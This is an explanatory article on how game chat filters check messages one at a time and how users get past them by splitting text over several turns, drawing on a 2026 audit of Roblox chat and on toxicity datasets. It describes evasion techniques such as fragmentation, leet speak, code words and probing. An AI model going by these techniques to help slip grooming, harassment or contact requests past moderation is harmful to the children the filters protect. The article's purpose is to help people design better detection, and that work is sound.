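# Split messages in chat: how users get past text filters over several turns, and how to catch them

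## How a chat filter checks text

A chat filter is software that checks the messages people send each other in a game or app and holds back text that breaks the platform's rules. Suppose a game blocks the word "banana". A player types it, and the others see ######. The player then sends "ban", "an" and "a" as three messages in a row. Each message passes the filter, and everyone in the chat can read the word down the left-hand side of the screen. In practice, the blocked text might be a slur, a phone number or the name of another app.

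This is a split message, meaning content that the filter would have stopped in a single message but that the user sent over several turns. A turn is one message from one participant, and each piece of a split message is a fragment. The filter in the example is a message-level filter because it checks each message separately. Many filters sold to game studios work this way.

### From the send button to the screen

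The filter checks a message after the player presses send. Roblox, an online game platform with a very young audience, makes developers responsible for filtering any text they display themselves. Roblox's *Text filtering* instructs them to wait until the user has submitted the text instead of checking it letter by letter. The function they call takes a string of text and the user ID of its author. On PlayFab Party, Microsoft's chat service for games, filtering depends on the recipient's setting. A player with moderation switched on gets filtered text whatever the sender has chosen, so two people can see different versions of the same message.

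Before matching, a filter usually normalises the text. It turns altered spellings, symbols and spacing into a standard form, so that "B4N4NA" and "b a n a n a" both become "banana". But a filter that deletes every space will also find "banana" in "urban analyst". In *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025) prepared their chat data by lower-casing it, expanding contractions, turning emoji into words and replacing web addresses with a marker. They also removed, as noise, any message with fewer than two words or numbers. That is a reasonable way to clean a dataset, but it would also remove a fragment such as "ban" sent on its own.

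The filter then checks the text against a word list, the oldest part of the system. Beamable, a company that runs the server side of games for studios, offers a built-in list of about 700 English terms. According to Beamable's *Profanity Filtering*, the list matches substrings, so it flags innocent words that contain a listed term, and it misses most real-world profanity, including everything outside English. If "ban" were on such a list, the filter would also flag "bank" and "husband". More careful filters use patterns that allow for common misspellings, or they list allowed words instead of banned ones. The strictest policy in Photon's *Chat Filter*, an add-on for another game-chat service, lets through only words that are close in spelling to a real word. The pieces of "banana" in "ban", "an" and "a" would pass this check because each is a real word.

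A classifier, by contrast, is a model trained on many labelled examples that scores each new text by how likely it is to break a rule. OpenAI's free moderation model, which Beamable recommends over its own list, returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, plus one overall flag, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Beamable suggests trying it on "I want to kill them", which the model reliably flags as violent even though no word in it would be on a profanity list. Single crude words often pass, because the model scores the meaning of the whole text. The list and the classifier therefore tend to fail on different messages, which is a good reason to run both.

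The platform acts only when the score reaches a chosen threshold. For the second version of its classifier for personal information, Roblox recommends thresholds of 0.60 for asking for such information, 0.55 for giving it and 0.10 for steering someone to another app. Lowering any of these thresholds catches more rule-breaking but also more innocent chat. Vivox, the chat service of the game-engine company Unity, shows severity levels instead of numbers. Each type of offence has its own level in Unity's *Chat filter settings*, so a game can forbid all links and still allow mild swearing.

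A filter can also have two thresholds. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen propose delivering messages that their classifier scores below 5%, removing those it scores above 95%, and passing the rest to a slower language model and, if doubt remains, to a person. Passing doubtful cases to a slower, better check is called escalation, and Roblox uses a version of it in production. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes a layer of rules, a set of small specialised models, and very large models for messages that the small ones classify with low confidence.

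What other players see depends on the product. Beamable rejects a bad group name but masks a bad chat message, replacing it with symbols. PlayFab masks only the offending words (partial masking), but if the service behind it judges a message offensive without identifying a term, the whole line is replaced with asterisks. Photon lets the studio choose between masking with hash marks and dropping the message. Roblox adds warnings and time-outs, which cut filtered chat messages by 5% in its own experiments. In March 2026 it also began rewording profanity instead of replacing it with hash marks, so "Hurry tf up!" might arrive as "Hurry up!". Some cases go to human moderators, but they can review only a small fraction of messages. Roblox (2025) estimates that moderating its chat by hand would take hundreds of thousands of people working around the clock.

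A designer also has to decide what happens when the filter itself fails. PlayFab masks the entire message. Beamable returns an error, and the player has to try again. Photon lets the studio choose between blocking messages and sending them unfiltered.

### One message per call

The documentation for PlayFab, Vivox and Beamable describes filters that check one message at a time. PlayFab detects the language of each text message, then passes or masks the message. For Vivox, Unity's *Filter and censor messages with the adaptive chat filter* requires developers to set the language "on a per-message basis", and its sample request contains one message, "Hey there buddy!", with no earlier lines. Beamable sends the player's text to OpenAI's model, which classifies one whole input string, and in chat that string is the message. If a player splits "banana" into the messages "ban", "an" and "a", a filter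 like this checks each piece separately and never checks the whole word.

Some systems do look at more than one message. Roblox's classifier for personal information reads the target message along with the chat before it. Unity's *Context analysis* also examines the conversation, but it sends detections to a moderation queue, where a person may act on them after the players have read the lines. Vivox has a spam setting that filters messages sent in rapid succession, so the system must track how quickly messages arrive, though not necessarily what they say when combined.

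Chat filters check messages one at a time mainly for speed. Players expect a message to appear at once, and Roblox handles 6.1 billion a day, an average of about 70,000 a second. When Roblox (2025) released its classifier for personal information to the public, it reported that the model gets more than 200,000 queries a second at peak times and answers nine in ten of them within a tenth of a second. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen put a word-list check at under one millisecond and a light classifier at under ten, against 700 milliseconds for a call to GPT-3.5 and 1.1 seconds for GPT-4. Those two language models are old now, but Roblox wrote in March 2026 that extremely large models do not work in real time, and it keeps them for uncertain cases. A check that needs only the current message can also run on any free server, without looking up the player's previous messages.

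Cost matters too, but perhaps less than one would think. PlayFab's filter runs on Azure AI Content Safety, which Microsoft bills by the "text record" of up to 1,000 characters (*Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane*). Anything shorter counts as a full record, so the message "a" costs as much to check as a long paragraph. *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) announced a launch price of $0.75 per 1,000 records. That is not a current quote, but at that rate a game with a million chat messages a day would pay $750 a day to check each message once.

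But the same billing rule means that ten chat lines of 40 characters fit easily into one record. A studio that calls the service directly could send each new message along with the nine before it and pay no more than for the message alone. The bill goes up when the studio adds a second check or moves to a more expensive model. OpenAI charges nothing for its moderation model, though it limits the rate of requests. For short chat lines, then, cost explains why studios avoid checking everything twice or with the best model, but it doesn't really explain why the one check they do pay for should cover only a single message.

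### Counting the errors

A small example can define the four terms needed to compare filters. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 chat messages break the rules. The filter flags 25 messages, of which 15 break the rules and ten are false positives, or innocent messages flagged by mistake. The filter misses the other five messages that break the rules.

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really break the rules, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking messages that the filter flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

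F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a filter can't easily get a high score by raising only one of them. A filter that flagged all 1,000 messages would have perfect recall but 2% precision, giving it an F1 of about 0.04.

The ten false positives can look worse or better depending on the denominator. They are 40% of everything the filter flagged, but only about 1% of the 980 innocent messages. The second figure is the false-positive rate, and vendors like to quote it. For the first version of its classifier for personal information, Roblox gives a recall of 98% at a false-positive rate of 1%, measured on an internal test set. Those are good numbers. Here is what they would yield in a million messages, depending on how common violations are:

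| Messages that break the rule | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 98,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,800 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 980 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98 | 9,999 | 1% |

The filter is equally good in every row, and only the share of messages that are violations changes. When violations are rare, wrongly flagging even 1% of the innocent messages produces far more false alarms than real hits. The only solutions are a much lower false-positive rate or a second check of whatever the filter flags.

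It is hard to know which row a given game belongs in. Roblox reports that it detected policy violations in as little as 0.01% of the content uploaded between February and December 2024, which would put it in the bottom row. But that figure combines text chat with audio and images and excludes violations the systems missed, so the rate for chat alone could be very different.

Test sets are often much richer in violations than live chat, and this flatters the precision that people measure on them. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen tried GPT-4 on 100 messages from the game Dota 2, of which 32 were toxic, and got a precision of 83% and a recall of 91%. Working back from those percentages, the model caught 29 of the 32 toxic messages and wrongly flagged 6 of the 68 clean ones. With the same error rates in a chat where one message in a thousand is toxic, precision would fall to about 1%. (With only 32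 toxic messages, each one is also worth three points of recall, so small differences between models in this test mean little.)

Their results also show a trade-off between missing toxic messages and wrongly flagging harmless ones. A light classifier reached 94% precision on a larger sample of the Dota 2 chat but found only 61% of the toxic messages. When the researchers added five labelled examples to GPT-3.5's instructions, its recall rose from 84% to 94%, but its precision fell from 63% to 49%. Which filter is better depends on how much harm a missed message does compared with a wrongly masked one, and the answer will be different for swearing among adults than for strangers asking children where they live.

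### Who splits messages

People split messages for much the same reasons they try to get round a filter in other ways. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik et al., 2026), an audit of chat in four popular games, describes users who split or reword messages to swear, insult someone, share or ask for contact details and, in the most worrying cases, approach children.

People often have harmless reasons for sending content that breaks the rules. Roblox notes that users share an account name from another platform to coordinate a game, or a phone number because they are making friends, and that a small number of people ask for the same details to lure someone to a place with less protection. A child giving a username to a friend and an adult trying to get one may type nearly the same fragments. Roblox therefore applies its rule regardless of intent. By default it blocks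 all the personal information it detects in chat, and it relaxes the rule only for adults and for users aged 13 to 17 who have verified each other as people they trust. Many people also send half a sentence at a time out of habit, without thinking about the filter.

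## What filtered users do next: the 2026 audit of Roblox chat

When Roblox masks a message, the sender can try again. The audit of Roblox chat, published in May 2026, examined which harmful messages get past the filter and, in unusual detail, what people type after it stops them.

### Filming the chat window

Roblox offers outsiders no interface for collecting chat, according to Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words*, so the researchers recorded the chat window on video. They recorded 336 hours of play on public servers in 2024 and 2025, across four games: Adopt Me!, Berry Avenue, Brookhaven and Royale High. The games cover two age settings, 9+ and 13+. Text-recognition software extracted about 2 million messages from 105,214 users, an average of roughly 18 per user.

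The researchers checked the software against a sample of chat they transcribed by hand, and it found 91.76% of the lines. A line counted as found if the software's version was at least 80% similar to the hand transcription, where similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of both versions. If the software misreads one letter, the line "banana" scores 2 × 5 / 12, or 83%, and still counts, but the line "ban" scores 2 × 2 / 6, or 67%, and does not. The software therefore probably did worse on short fragments than the overall figure suggests.

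A second cleaning step matters more. The video captures each chat line many times while it stays on screen, so the researchers removed lines that were more than 85% similar. This may also have removed real retries. If a player types "do you like banana" and then "do you like b4nana", 17 of the 18 characters match. The lines are 94% similar by the formula above, so one of them could be removed as a duplicate. The fragments "ban", "an" and "a" would survive because they are too different from the full sentence. If the cleaning worked this way, it made splitting look more common than small spelling changes.

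The software often read the hash marks in masked text as an "H" or a "4", so the researchers wrote rules to tell a row of hash marks from "AHHHH" or "HAHAHA". They also ignored masks of only one or two symbols. Their counts for the individual games add up to 88,723 masked lines out of 1,941,005, or about 4.6%. The printed total is 88,273, apparently because two digits were swapped. The 4.6% rate is hundreds of times the 0.01% that Roblox reports for uploaded content of all kinds, though some of the masked lines may have been innocent.

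### Choosing 94 users to read

To study evasion, the researchers read the chat of users whose messages the filter had masked at least seven times. They chose these users to cover all four games and a range of masking rates, from nearly every message to fewer than half. They stopped when three groups of users in a row had added no new technique, a point called saturation. By then they had read 12,612 messages from 94 users.

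This is a sensible way to collect the range of tricks people use, but it can't show how common each one is. The 94 users are fewer than one in a thousand of those recorded, and they came from a small pool. At seven lines each, the 88,723 masked lines could have come from at most 12,674 people, or 12% of all users. The real number must be lower because many masked lines belonged to people with fewer than seven or many more. A player who gave up after one masked line never entered the sample. The audit therefore describes how persistent users try again, but doesn't show what share of all filtered users do so.

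### Three ways to split a message

The researchers saw splitting, which they call multi-line fragmentation, more often than any other pattern in this sample, but they give no count or rate for it. Their examples take three forms.

In the first, the filter masks a whole message and the user rebuilds it over later turns. For example, "I want a banana" becomes a row of hash marks, so the player sends "I want", "a ban" and "ana". In the audit's example, a user followed a long masked message with the start of a sentence, another masked piece and one last word. In the visible parts, read together, the user said they wanted to die. Calling this evasion seems odd, because the user may have been asking for help. If so, hiding the message more thoroughly would have been the wrong response.

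In the second form, the filter masks part of a sentence and the user completes it. For example, a user whose message appears as "I ate a ######" might then send "ate a", "ban" and "ana". The audit's example begins with a player complaining about what someone had called them. Roblox masked most of the sentence, so the player repeated it in pieces over four more messages. The filter masked the insult again, and the player ended with a three-letter abbreviation that got through. The researchers describe this as an insult sequence, but the player appears to have been reporting someone else's insult.

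The third form splits a single word across turns, as with "ban", "an" and "a". In the real case, one user asked another about their school grade, learned that they were young, and then asked for a phone number. The user first tried a symbol for the word "number", then sent something that Roblox masked, and finally sent the word itself in two pieces, with the last letter on its own line. A filter that rejoined the pieces would get an ordinary English word. The request is dangerous because of who is asking whom, which the filter could detect only by reading the earlier lines.

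In all of these cases the researchers saw the chat only after moderation, so they had to infer the text behind the hash marks from what the user sent next. This inference is fairly reliable when the new pieces complete a half-visible sentence, but less reliable when Roblox has masked an entire message. If Roblox keeps the original text, it could check these inferences by comparing that text with the pieces.

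### Five other techniques, often used together

The audit names five more techniques. The examples here are invented:

| Technique | What the user does | With "banana" |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical retry | Rewords the message or gives the same information in another form | "My favourite is banana", then "banana is my favourite" |
| Altered spelling | Changes letters, spacing or punctuation | "bananna", "ba. nana" |
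| Code word | Uses an abbreviation or substitute that others will understand | "bnn" |
| Leet speak | Swaps letters for digits or symbols that look or sound similar | "b4n4n4" |
| Probing | Tries one version after another to find out what passes | "bnn", then "the fruit that starts with bana" |

The categories overlap a good deal. The complaint about an insult appears in the audit twice, once as splitting and once as a code word. After Roblox completely masked another user's first message, that user asked for someone's name in two turns and replaced a letter with a symbol in the second. The researchers classify this as leet speak, but a filter would have to join the two messages and normalise the spelling to recover the question.

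Their main example of lexical retry is also a split message. A user announced "a code" and sent digits in short groups, one group per message. The first two groups got through and Roblox masked the next two, so the user switched to writing the digits as words, again one per message. The researchers point out that this would work for a phone number, though this may not have been one, since the user called it a code.

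Probing produced the most elaborate sequence. A user asked whether other players had Discord, a chat app outside Roblox, and the filter masked the name. The user tried an abbreviation, complained about the masking, and then used three messages to describe how the name begins and ends. Joining those messages wouldn't produce "Discord", because the user had put a description between its two halves. In another case, a conversation about which city someone lived in ended with a question about the local time, which narrows down a location without naming any place.

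The finding that splitting was the most frequent pattern depends partly on how the researchers sorted their cases. Four of the five other categories contain at least one example in which the user also spread the content over several turns. This overlap is more useful to a filter designer than the ranking, because a test set in which each message uses only one trick would be easier than real chat.

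### What got through

To find out which harms escape the filter, the researchers used the whole collection. They had a language model sort the conversations into safe and unsafe, then read some of those it marked unsafe with high confidence. In an earlier test, the model had missed more than a quarter of the unsafe conversations, so the researchers treat their results as a lower bound.

Of the 440 conversations they read, 322 really were unsafe, or 73%. The share varied a lot between types of harm. The last column in this table applies each share to all the conversations that the model flagged, which gives a rough idea of how many real cases there were:

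| Type of content | Flagged by the model | Confirmed by the researchers | Rough number of real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 1,350 | 51 of 60 | 1,150 |
| Profanity | 1,425 | 32 of 40 | 1,140 |
| Grooming | 1,255 | 54 of 80 | 850 |
| Threats and violence | 923 | 49 of 60 | 750 |
| Sexual content | 1,231 | 39 of 80 | 600 |
| Hate speech | 273 | 29 of 40 | 200 |
| Self-harm | 192 | 14 of 20 | 130 |
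| Requests for personal information | 91 | 17 of 20 | 80 |
| Moving to another platform | 40 | 37 of 40 | 40 |

(One conversation can appear in several rows. For self-harm and for moving to another platform, the audit also prints different numbers of conversations read, 120 and 37. The figures here are the confirmed and rejected cases added together, which match the printed total of 440.)

Bullying and profanity were both more common than grooming in the table's estimates, which adjust for the number of conversations read in each category. The researchers read 80 conversations flagged for grooming and only 60 flagged for bullying. The estimates are rough, since each rests on a few dozen conversations, but they don't support the researchers' conclusion that grooming dominates the harmful behaviour they found. Help Net Security repeated that conclusion, reporting that grooming was the most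 common pattern in the reviewed sample.

In the grooming category, the researchers describe users who asked children their age, pressed them for intimate pictures in return for items in the game, or tried to move the conversation to another app. In one exchange, a player gave clues to where they were and asked for an address, and the other user wanted to meet that day. Much of this used everyday words, so asking for a username or suggesting a meeting might pass any word list. The pattern appears only over several messages, whether or not anyone split them on purpose.

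The model's instructions counted even mild swearing, such as "damn", as unsafe, so the roughly 14% of all conversations it labelled "absolutely unsafe" include both trivial and grave cases. The figure also covers only public servers. The researchers didn't record on private servers, where an adult and a child might talk with nobody else watching, so the pattern of harm there could be quite different.

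### A small group with many masked messages

A small group of users accounted for most of the masked messages, and the researchers saw these users keep looking for new ways round the filter after it had stopped them. The researchers don't give the group's share of users or of masked messages, so it's hard to judge how small it was.

Part of the unevenness must come from how much people talk. A player who sends 200 messages while being recorded has more chances to reach seven masked ones than a player who sends ten. But talkativeness can't explain everything. The audit lists eight users as examples, each with between 11 and 18 masked messages. The lowest share of masked messages among them was 43%, roughly ten times the average for the whole collection. For two of the eight, every recorded message contained masked text.

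The researchers infer that Roblox decides mostly message by message and takes little account of a user's history. That fits what they saw, but they could see little of what happens to accounts. Roblox also suspends users, and a study by a Northeastern researcher and a team at Roblox found that longer suspensions made repeat offences less likely, according to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*. Some of the persistent users may have lost their accounts the next day. Roblox also began issuing warnings in May 2025, according to Sumsub (2026), so players in the audit's 2024 recordings weren't getting them yet. The audit does show that masking alone failed to stop these users while the researchers were recording them.

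### Has Roblox answered?

Roblox doesn't appear to have replied to the audit in public, and Help Net Security's report includes no comment from it. The researchers wrote that they were passing their findings to Roblox, including examples of how users get round the filter. The company is defending lawsuits over child safety in Kentucky and Los Angeles County, which could be a reason to say little, so I wouldn't read its silence as agreement with the findings.

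In March 2026, before the audit came out, Roblox announced stronger text filters meant to catch more attempts to bypass its rules. All the recordings are older than that change, so some of the tricks in them may no longer work. Nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the audit since.

*Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026) reported in November that Roblox detects at most 98% of personal information in English chats. The audit neither confirms nor refutes this figure. Its researchers saw messages that got through but couldn't count the attempts Roblox had blocked, so they couldn't calculate a detection rate. Their analysis also covers only English, so it can't show whether splitting works better in a language such as Arabic, where Roblox's tools are weaker.

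### Splitting on other platforms

Users were splitting messages long before the audit. In a 2014 blog post about children's online games, Yarosh listed ways children got round filters that allowed only approved dictionary words. One was to type a single letter on each chat line until the letters spelled a forbidden word. Some sites had already made this impossible, including Petpet Park, Yarosh's main example. Children there found other routes, such as combining permitted words that together sounded like a place name. A live monitor removed one child for this almost immediately, but Yarosh noted that the damage could be done before a monitor stepped in.

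Splitting longer texts has mixed results. Wang et al. (2026) interviewed fans who write and share stories on Chinese platforms. One writer couldn't get an article past the review system of Lofter, a site for such work, but posted it without a single deletion after cutting it into three parts. Another time, Lofter accepted the 4,000-word first half of a piece whole but blocked it when the writer divided it into two 2,000-word segments. The writer suspected that the system was learning to recognise the work and stopped experimenting. An outsider can't tell whether the writer was right, but the case shows that splitting can also make things worse for the sender.

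It also suggests that some users may only want to get harmless text past the filter, a motive that is easy to miss in the Roblox examples. Several of the writers had posted articles they considered clean, and most platforms didn't tell them which word had caused the trouble, so they had to change the text and resubmit it to find out. A Roblox player who sees a harmless sentence turn into hash marks is in much the same position and may send it in pieces.

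Splitting a message gets past some of the filter rules on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service with over a billion users. Xiong and Knockel, in *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering*, explain that WeChat blocks a message if it contains every part of a listed combination of keywords. If the list paired "banana" with "milkshake", a user could send the two words separately and both would arrive. In tests quoted by Techdirt's *China's Precision Censorship Machine Allows Some Controversial Keywords* (2017), researchers found that keywords WeChat censored in combination went through when sent alone. The tests showed that this gap existed but didn't measure how many ordinary users took advantage of it.

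### Ordinary chat also comes in pieces

*CONDA* (2021), which presents a collection of labelled chat from Dota 2, reports that it was useful to merge consecutive lines from the same player before labelling them. In its example, a player sent "easiest", "game" and "of my life" as three messages. A filter that treated three short lines in a row as suspicious would flag this boast.

Short messages are normal in games because players have to type between moves. *Linguistic Analysis of Toxic Behavior in an Online Video Game* (2014) compared more than 57 million messages from League of Legends. Players accused of toxic behaviour wrote 3.1 words per message on average, and typical players wrote 2.7. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if short messages were a sign of trouble.

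Groups also differ in how they split messages. In *Discourse Structures in Instant Messaging*, Baron studied where in a sentence's grammar American college students split their instant messages. By this measure, conversations between men were closer to speech, and those between women were closer to traditional writing. A rule that reacted only to message splits could therefore flag some groups more often than others, even if they violated the platform's rules equally often.

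A masked message just before the fragments is better evidence of a retry than the fragments alone, and most of the audit's examples contain one. It still doesn't establish intent, since the filter may have masked something harmless. If a user expects a message to be masked and splits it from the start, there is no masked message to detect.

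## Why checking one message at a time misses a split message

A filter that checks each message on its own misses "banana" sent as "ban", "an" and "a" for four reasons. A studio that addresses only one of them will still let many split messages through.

### The word crosses a message boundary

A word list can't find "banana" when it checks each message separately, because none of the three contains the whole word. Normalisation can delete the spaces in "b a n a n a" because they are characters in the message, but it can't remove the break between two messages, which isn't a character in either one.

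A user has plenty of choice about where to put the breaks. "Banana" has six letters and therefore five gaps between letters, and the user can cut or not cut at each gap. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 patterns, one of which has no cuts and leaves the word whole. For a word of n letters, the number of ways to split it with the letters in order is

2^(n−1) − 1

This comes to 31 for "banana" and 511 for a ten-digit phone number.

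A studio can't stop most split messages by blocking the pieces, because many of the pieces also appear in ordinary chat. The 31 ways of cutting "banana" use only 14 different pieces, but "a", "an" and "ban" are ordinary words, "nan" is a kind of bread, and "nana" is what some children call their grandmother. Only "bana", "anan", "banan" and "anana" look safe to block, and blocking all four would stop 5 of the 31 cuts. A phone number splits into short strings of digits, which players also type to give scores and prices.

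A classifier doesn't depend on exact strings, but it still receives the pieces of a split message separately. Kaushik and Hasan saw Roblox's filter mask a whole phrase at once, which a plain word list wouldn't do. Users still got words past the filter by splitting them.

### Some evidence adds up and some doesn't

The filter could keep its separate checks and add up the scores, which works well for some content. Suppose a game bans all talk of bananas, and one player in 100 is talking about them. A player sends "it's yellow", "you peel it" and "monkeys love it", each of which is six times as common in talk about bananas as in other chat. The odds that the player is talking about bananas start at 1 to 99. One such line raises them to 6 to 99, a probability of about 6%, so a filter that checks each line by itself and acts at 50% lets them all through.

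Together, the lines are much stronger evidence. If the three clues are independent, their effects multiply to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, which makes the odds 216 to 99, a probability of about 69%. The filter can calculate this without reading the lines together, by keeping one running total per player and adding the logarithm of each new ratio.

Combining the scores of separate messages doesn't help when a player splits "banana" into "ban", "an" and "a", because each piece looks harmless on its own. If a classifier scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the sum is 0.04 and the maximum is 0.02. A second player who sends "a", "an" and "ban" gets the same sum and maximum, although those pieces spell "aanban". No threshold on either number can flag the first player without flagging the second. A threshold on the sum low enough to catch both would also flag anyone who sent four harmless messages scoring 0.01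 each.

Keeping the scores in order doesn't solve the problem. If "can" also scores 0.02, then "can", "an" and "a" give the same three numbers in the same order as the pieces of "banana". The difference between the two words disappeared when the classifier turned each text into a score. (A score that was different for every possible text would preserve it, but that would amount to storing the message in code.)

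HaRe, an earlier system for League of Legends chat, avoids this loss. *GameTox* (Naseem, Shiwakoti and colleagues, 2025) describes HaRe as updating its estimate of a player's toxicity with every new message. HaRe joins all the player's messages and classifies the combined text instead of adding up scores, so the letters are still in the text it checks.

Sometimes even the joined text doesn't contain the word. Roblox (2025) describes users who write "alpha", "bravo" and "Charlie" for A, B and C, or refer to a platform without naming it. Someone could spell "banana" this way over six messages, and the combined text would contain only "bravo", "alpha" and "november".

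*CONDA* gives a milder example from Dota 2, in which one chat line is "worst hookshot ever" and a later one is "not a good pudg" (Pudge is a character in the game). The later line contains no insulting word, but after the earlier one it reads as a dig at another player. A filter has to interpret the two lines together to catch it.

### Training data come one line at a time

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. If every example is a single line with its own label, the classifier is unlikely to learn that "ban", "an" and "a" together break a rule.

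*CONDA* came closer to what is needed than most collections. It merged a player's consecutive lines into one entry and instructed annotators to consider the earlier conversation. If a player had split "banana", the annotators would have seen all the pieces together.

In *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023) split the merged entries back into single lines because they were building ToxBuster, a model that classifies each line as it arrives, before the player's next line exists. If the annotators had called an entry explicitly toxic, a line from it kept that label only if it contained at least one word marked as toxic. The remaining lines became "other", the class for everything that isn't toxic. For all other entries, every line took the label of the whole entry.

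Suppose "banana" is on the list of toxic words and annotators have correctly marked "ban", "an" and "a" as explicitly toxic. None of the three lines contains a listed word, so all three count as harmless after the cut. A model trained on these labels would learn to ignore a split message that the annotators had caught.

Implicitly toxic entries can have the opposite problem. If the annotators labeled the three-line boast "easiest", "game", "of my life" as implicitly toxic, the line "game" now counts as toxic by itself.

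The rule makes sense when one line of an entry has a swear word and the next is harmless, which may be the more common case. ToxBuster also reads earlier chat, so it would receive "ban" and "an" along with "a", but under these labels the correct answer for the final "a" is still "other". Yang and colleagues mention the merged labelling as a possible reason why chat history hardly improved the results for Dota 2.

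The change affected a large part of the data. *CONDA* has 44,869 entries, and the cut-up version has 62,483 lines from the same 1,921 matches. If nothing else changed, between 28% and 56% of those lines came from merged entries, depending on how many lines each merged entry held.

The published counts don't quite fit the rule, though. *CONDA*'s percentages imply about 8,200 toxic words in the whole collection, but the cut-up version has 10,511 explicitly toxic lines, each of which should contain at least one toxic word. Yang and colleagues may have used a longer word list, or many lines may have kept the label of their original entry. Anyone who trains a filter on this version should check which explanation is right.

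### The GameTox shared task

Newer data haven't solved the problem. In 2026, 35 teams took part in a shared task, a competition in which researchers build systems for the same data. Their task, according to EEUCA's *Call for workshop papers and Shared Task participation*, was to "classify a player's message" from the online game World of Tanks. The data were GameTox's roughly 53,000 messages, and the six labels were non-toxic, insults, other offensive text, hate and harassment, threats, and extremism.

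The task scores each message in isolation. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (Karki, Kafle and Ghimire, 2026) defines the input as one utterance, and its system receives only the raw message when it makes a prediction. *PSK@EEUCA 2026* (Pulipaka, 2026) describes the fourth-placed system, which uses a prompt that defines each label and then gives a single message.

Joining a player's lines would have been difficult in any case, because Naseem and colleagues removed usernames and other identifiers to protect players' privacy, and they describe no other link between messages from the same sender. If "ban", "an" and "a" were in the data, they would be three unrelated entries, each presumably labelled non-toxic. A system could classify all three as harmless and be scored correct on each.

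One of the best systems shows how this can affect a filter's design. Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026), in *thaulab@EEUCA 2026*, came third with two classifiers and a set of rules for cases where the classifiers disagree. One rule checks whom a toxic word is aimed at by looking for a pronoun earlier in the same message. If "banana" were an insult, the rule would label "you banana" as an insult. But if a player sent "you" and then "banana", the second message would have no pronoun, and the rule would call it non-toxic. (In World of Tanks, "banana" is actually a place on a map, and the system lists it as a game term.)

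The labels are also inconsistent. GameTox messages are typically only two to four words or word pieces long, so the same text often appears many times. Pulipaka found that 40% of the training messages were exact duplicates, although Naseem and colleagues report removing all duplicated text. "Wtf" appears 208 times, with 77% of the copies labelled as other offensive text and 22% as non-toxic. A system that always gives the same answer to the same message can match at most 161 of the 208 labels.

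Guragain and colleagues count 7,416 training messages (17.3%) whose text has conflicting labels, and they attribute the conflicts to the different situations in which players typed the same words. If they are right, the conflicts are a good reason to give a classifier more context. But some may just be inconsistent labelling, because the annotators were checking labels that ChatGPT had suggested, and Naseem and colleagues describe no step in which the annotators saw the surrounding chat. The 17.3% figure also overstates the disagreement, since more than a third of those messages are "gg" (short for "good game"), and 99.9% of the "gg" messages have the same label.

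The competition's scores need some caution too. The organisers ranked teams by macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the six labels. Threats and extremism therefore made up a third of the score, though only 11 of the 5,375 test messages had those labels. The winning score was 0.70, but a studio can't tell from that score or the ranking whether a system would catch a split message.

### Readers can still see the earlier lines

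The Roblox chat window shows everyone's messages in the order they arrive, so when "a" appears, "ban" and "an" are usually still above it. Other players' messages may come in between, especially in Adopt Me!, where a server holds up to 48 people, but readers can follow one sender's messages by name. Roblox also shows messages in bubbles above the players' characters. Each bubble shows only one message, so people reading the bubbles have to remember the earlier pieces, which isn't hard with three short ones.

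A message-level filter keeps no record of those pieces, so it returns the same result for "a" whether the player's previous messages were "ban" and "an" or "hello" and "there".

Keeping earlier messages in the filter's memory would fix only part of this. By the time "a" arrives, the filter has already delivered "ban" and "an" because it had no good reason to stop either. It can mask the last letter, but most readers will guess the word anyway. Unless the platform can remove lines already on the screen, it may detect a split message too late to hide it.

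### Which context does the classifier get?

A classifier can use only the text it receives, so even a modern one that understands context may miss a split message. The quickest way to check is to look at the request the game sends it when the player types "a". If the request contains only "a", even an excellent model can't recover the word.

Naseem and colleagues, for example, describe a "context-aware understanding" of harmful messages, which they get by labelling each word as well as the whole message. The context here is the rest of the same message. *Context-Aware Toxicity Detection in Game Chat* (2026), published by the games company Activision, compares wider kinds of context: information about the match, earlier interactions and the history of the conversation. A model might know which team a player is on without having seen the pieces of a split message, such as "ban" or "an". The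 conversation history is the obvious place to find them.

Some services let the developer decide whether to send context with a message. Google's *Class*, a reference page for its comment-scoring service, describes a separate field for context, such as an article or the previous comment. The developer has to fill in this field, so a game that sends only the new message gets a score for that message alone.

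Roblox's classifier for personal information is an exception because it also reads the earlier chat, which Roblox says is a change from the first version. That could help it catch a request for a phone number split over two messages. But it is designed to find personal information, so it wouldn't be the right tool for a split slur.

Roblox (2026) also describes the very large models in its general text filter as better at "assessing more context". This could mean reading earlier messages or just reading the current one more closely. Either way, the filter sends these models only the doubtful cases, and a lone "a" is unlikely to be one. The two-threshold design that Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen propose has the same weakness. If "ban" scores 0.02, it never reaches the slower model.

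A model that reads many lines at once can still miss a message that is split between two blocks of text. Kaushik and Hasan divided the Roblox chat into blocks of 50 lines and gave these to a language model. If "ban" and "an" were the last two lines of one block, "a" would be the first line of the next. A message spread over three consecutive lines is divided this way at 2 of the 50 possible starting positions, or 4% of the time. The model also made many mistakes with the text it had. In the test where it missed more than a quarter of the unsafe conversations, its precision was only 31%.

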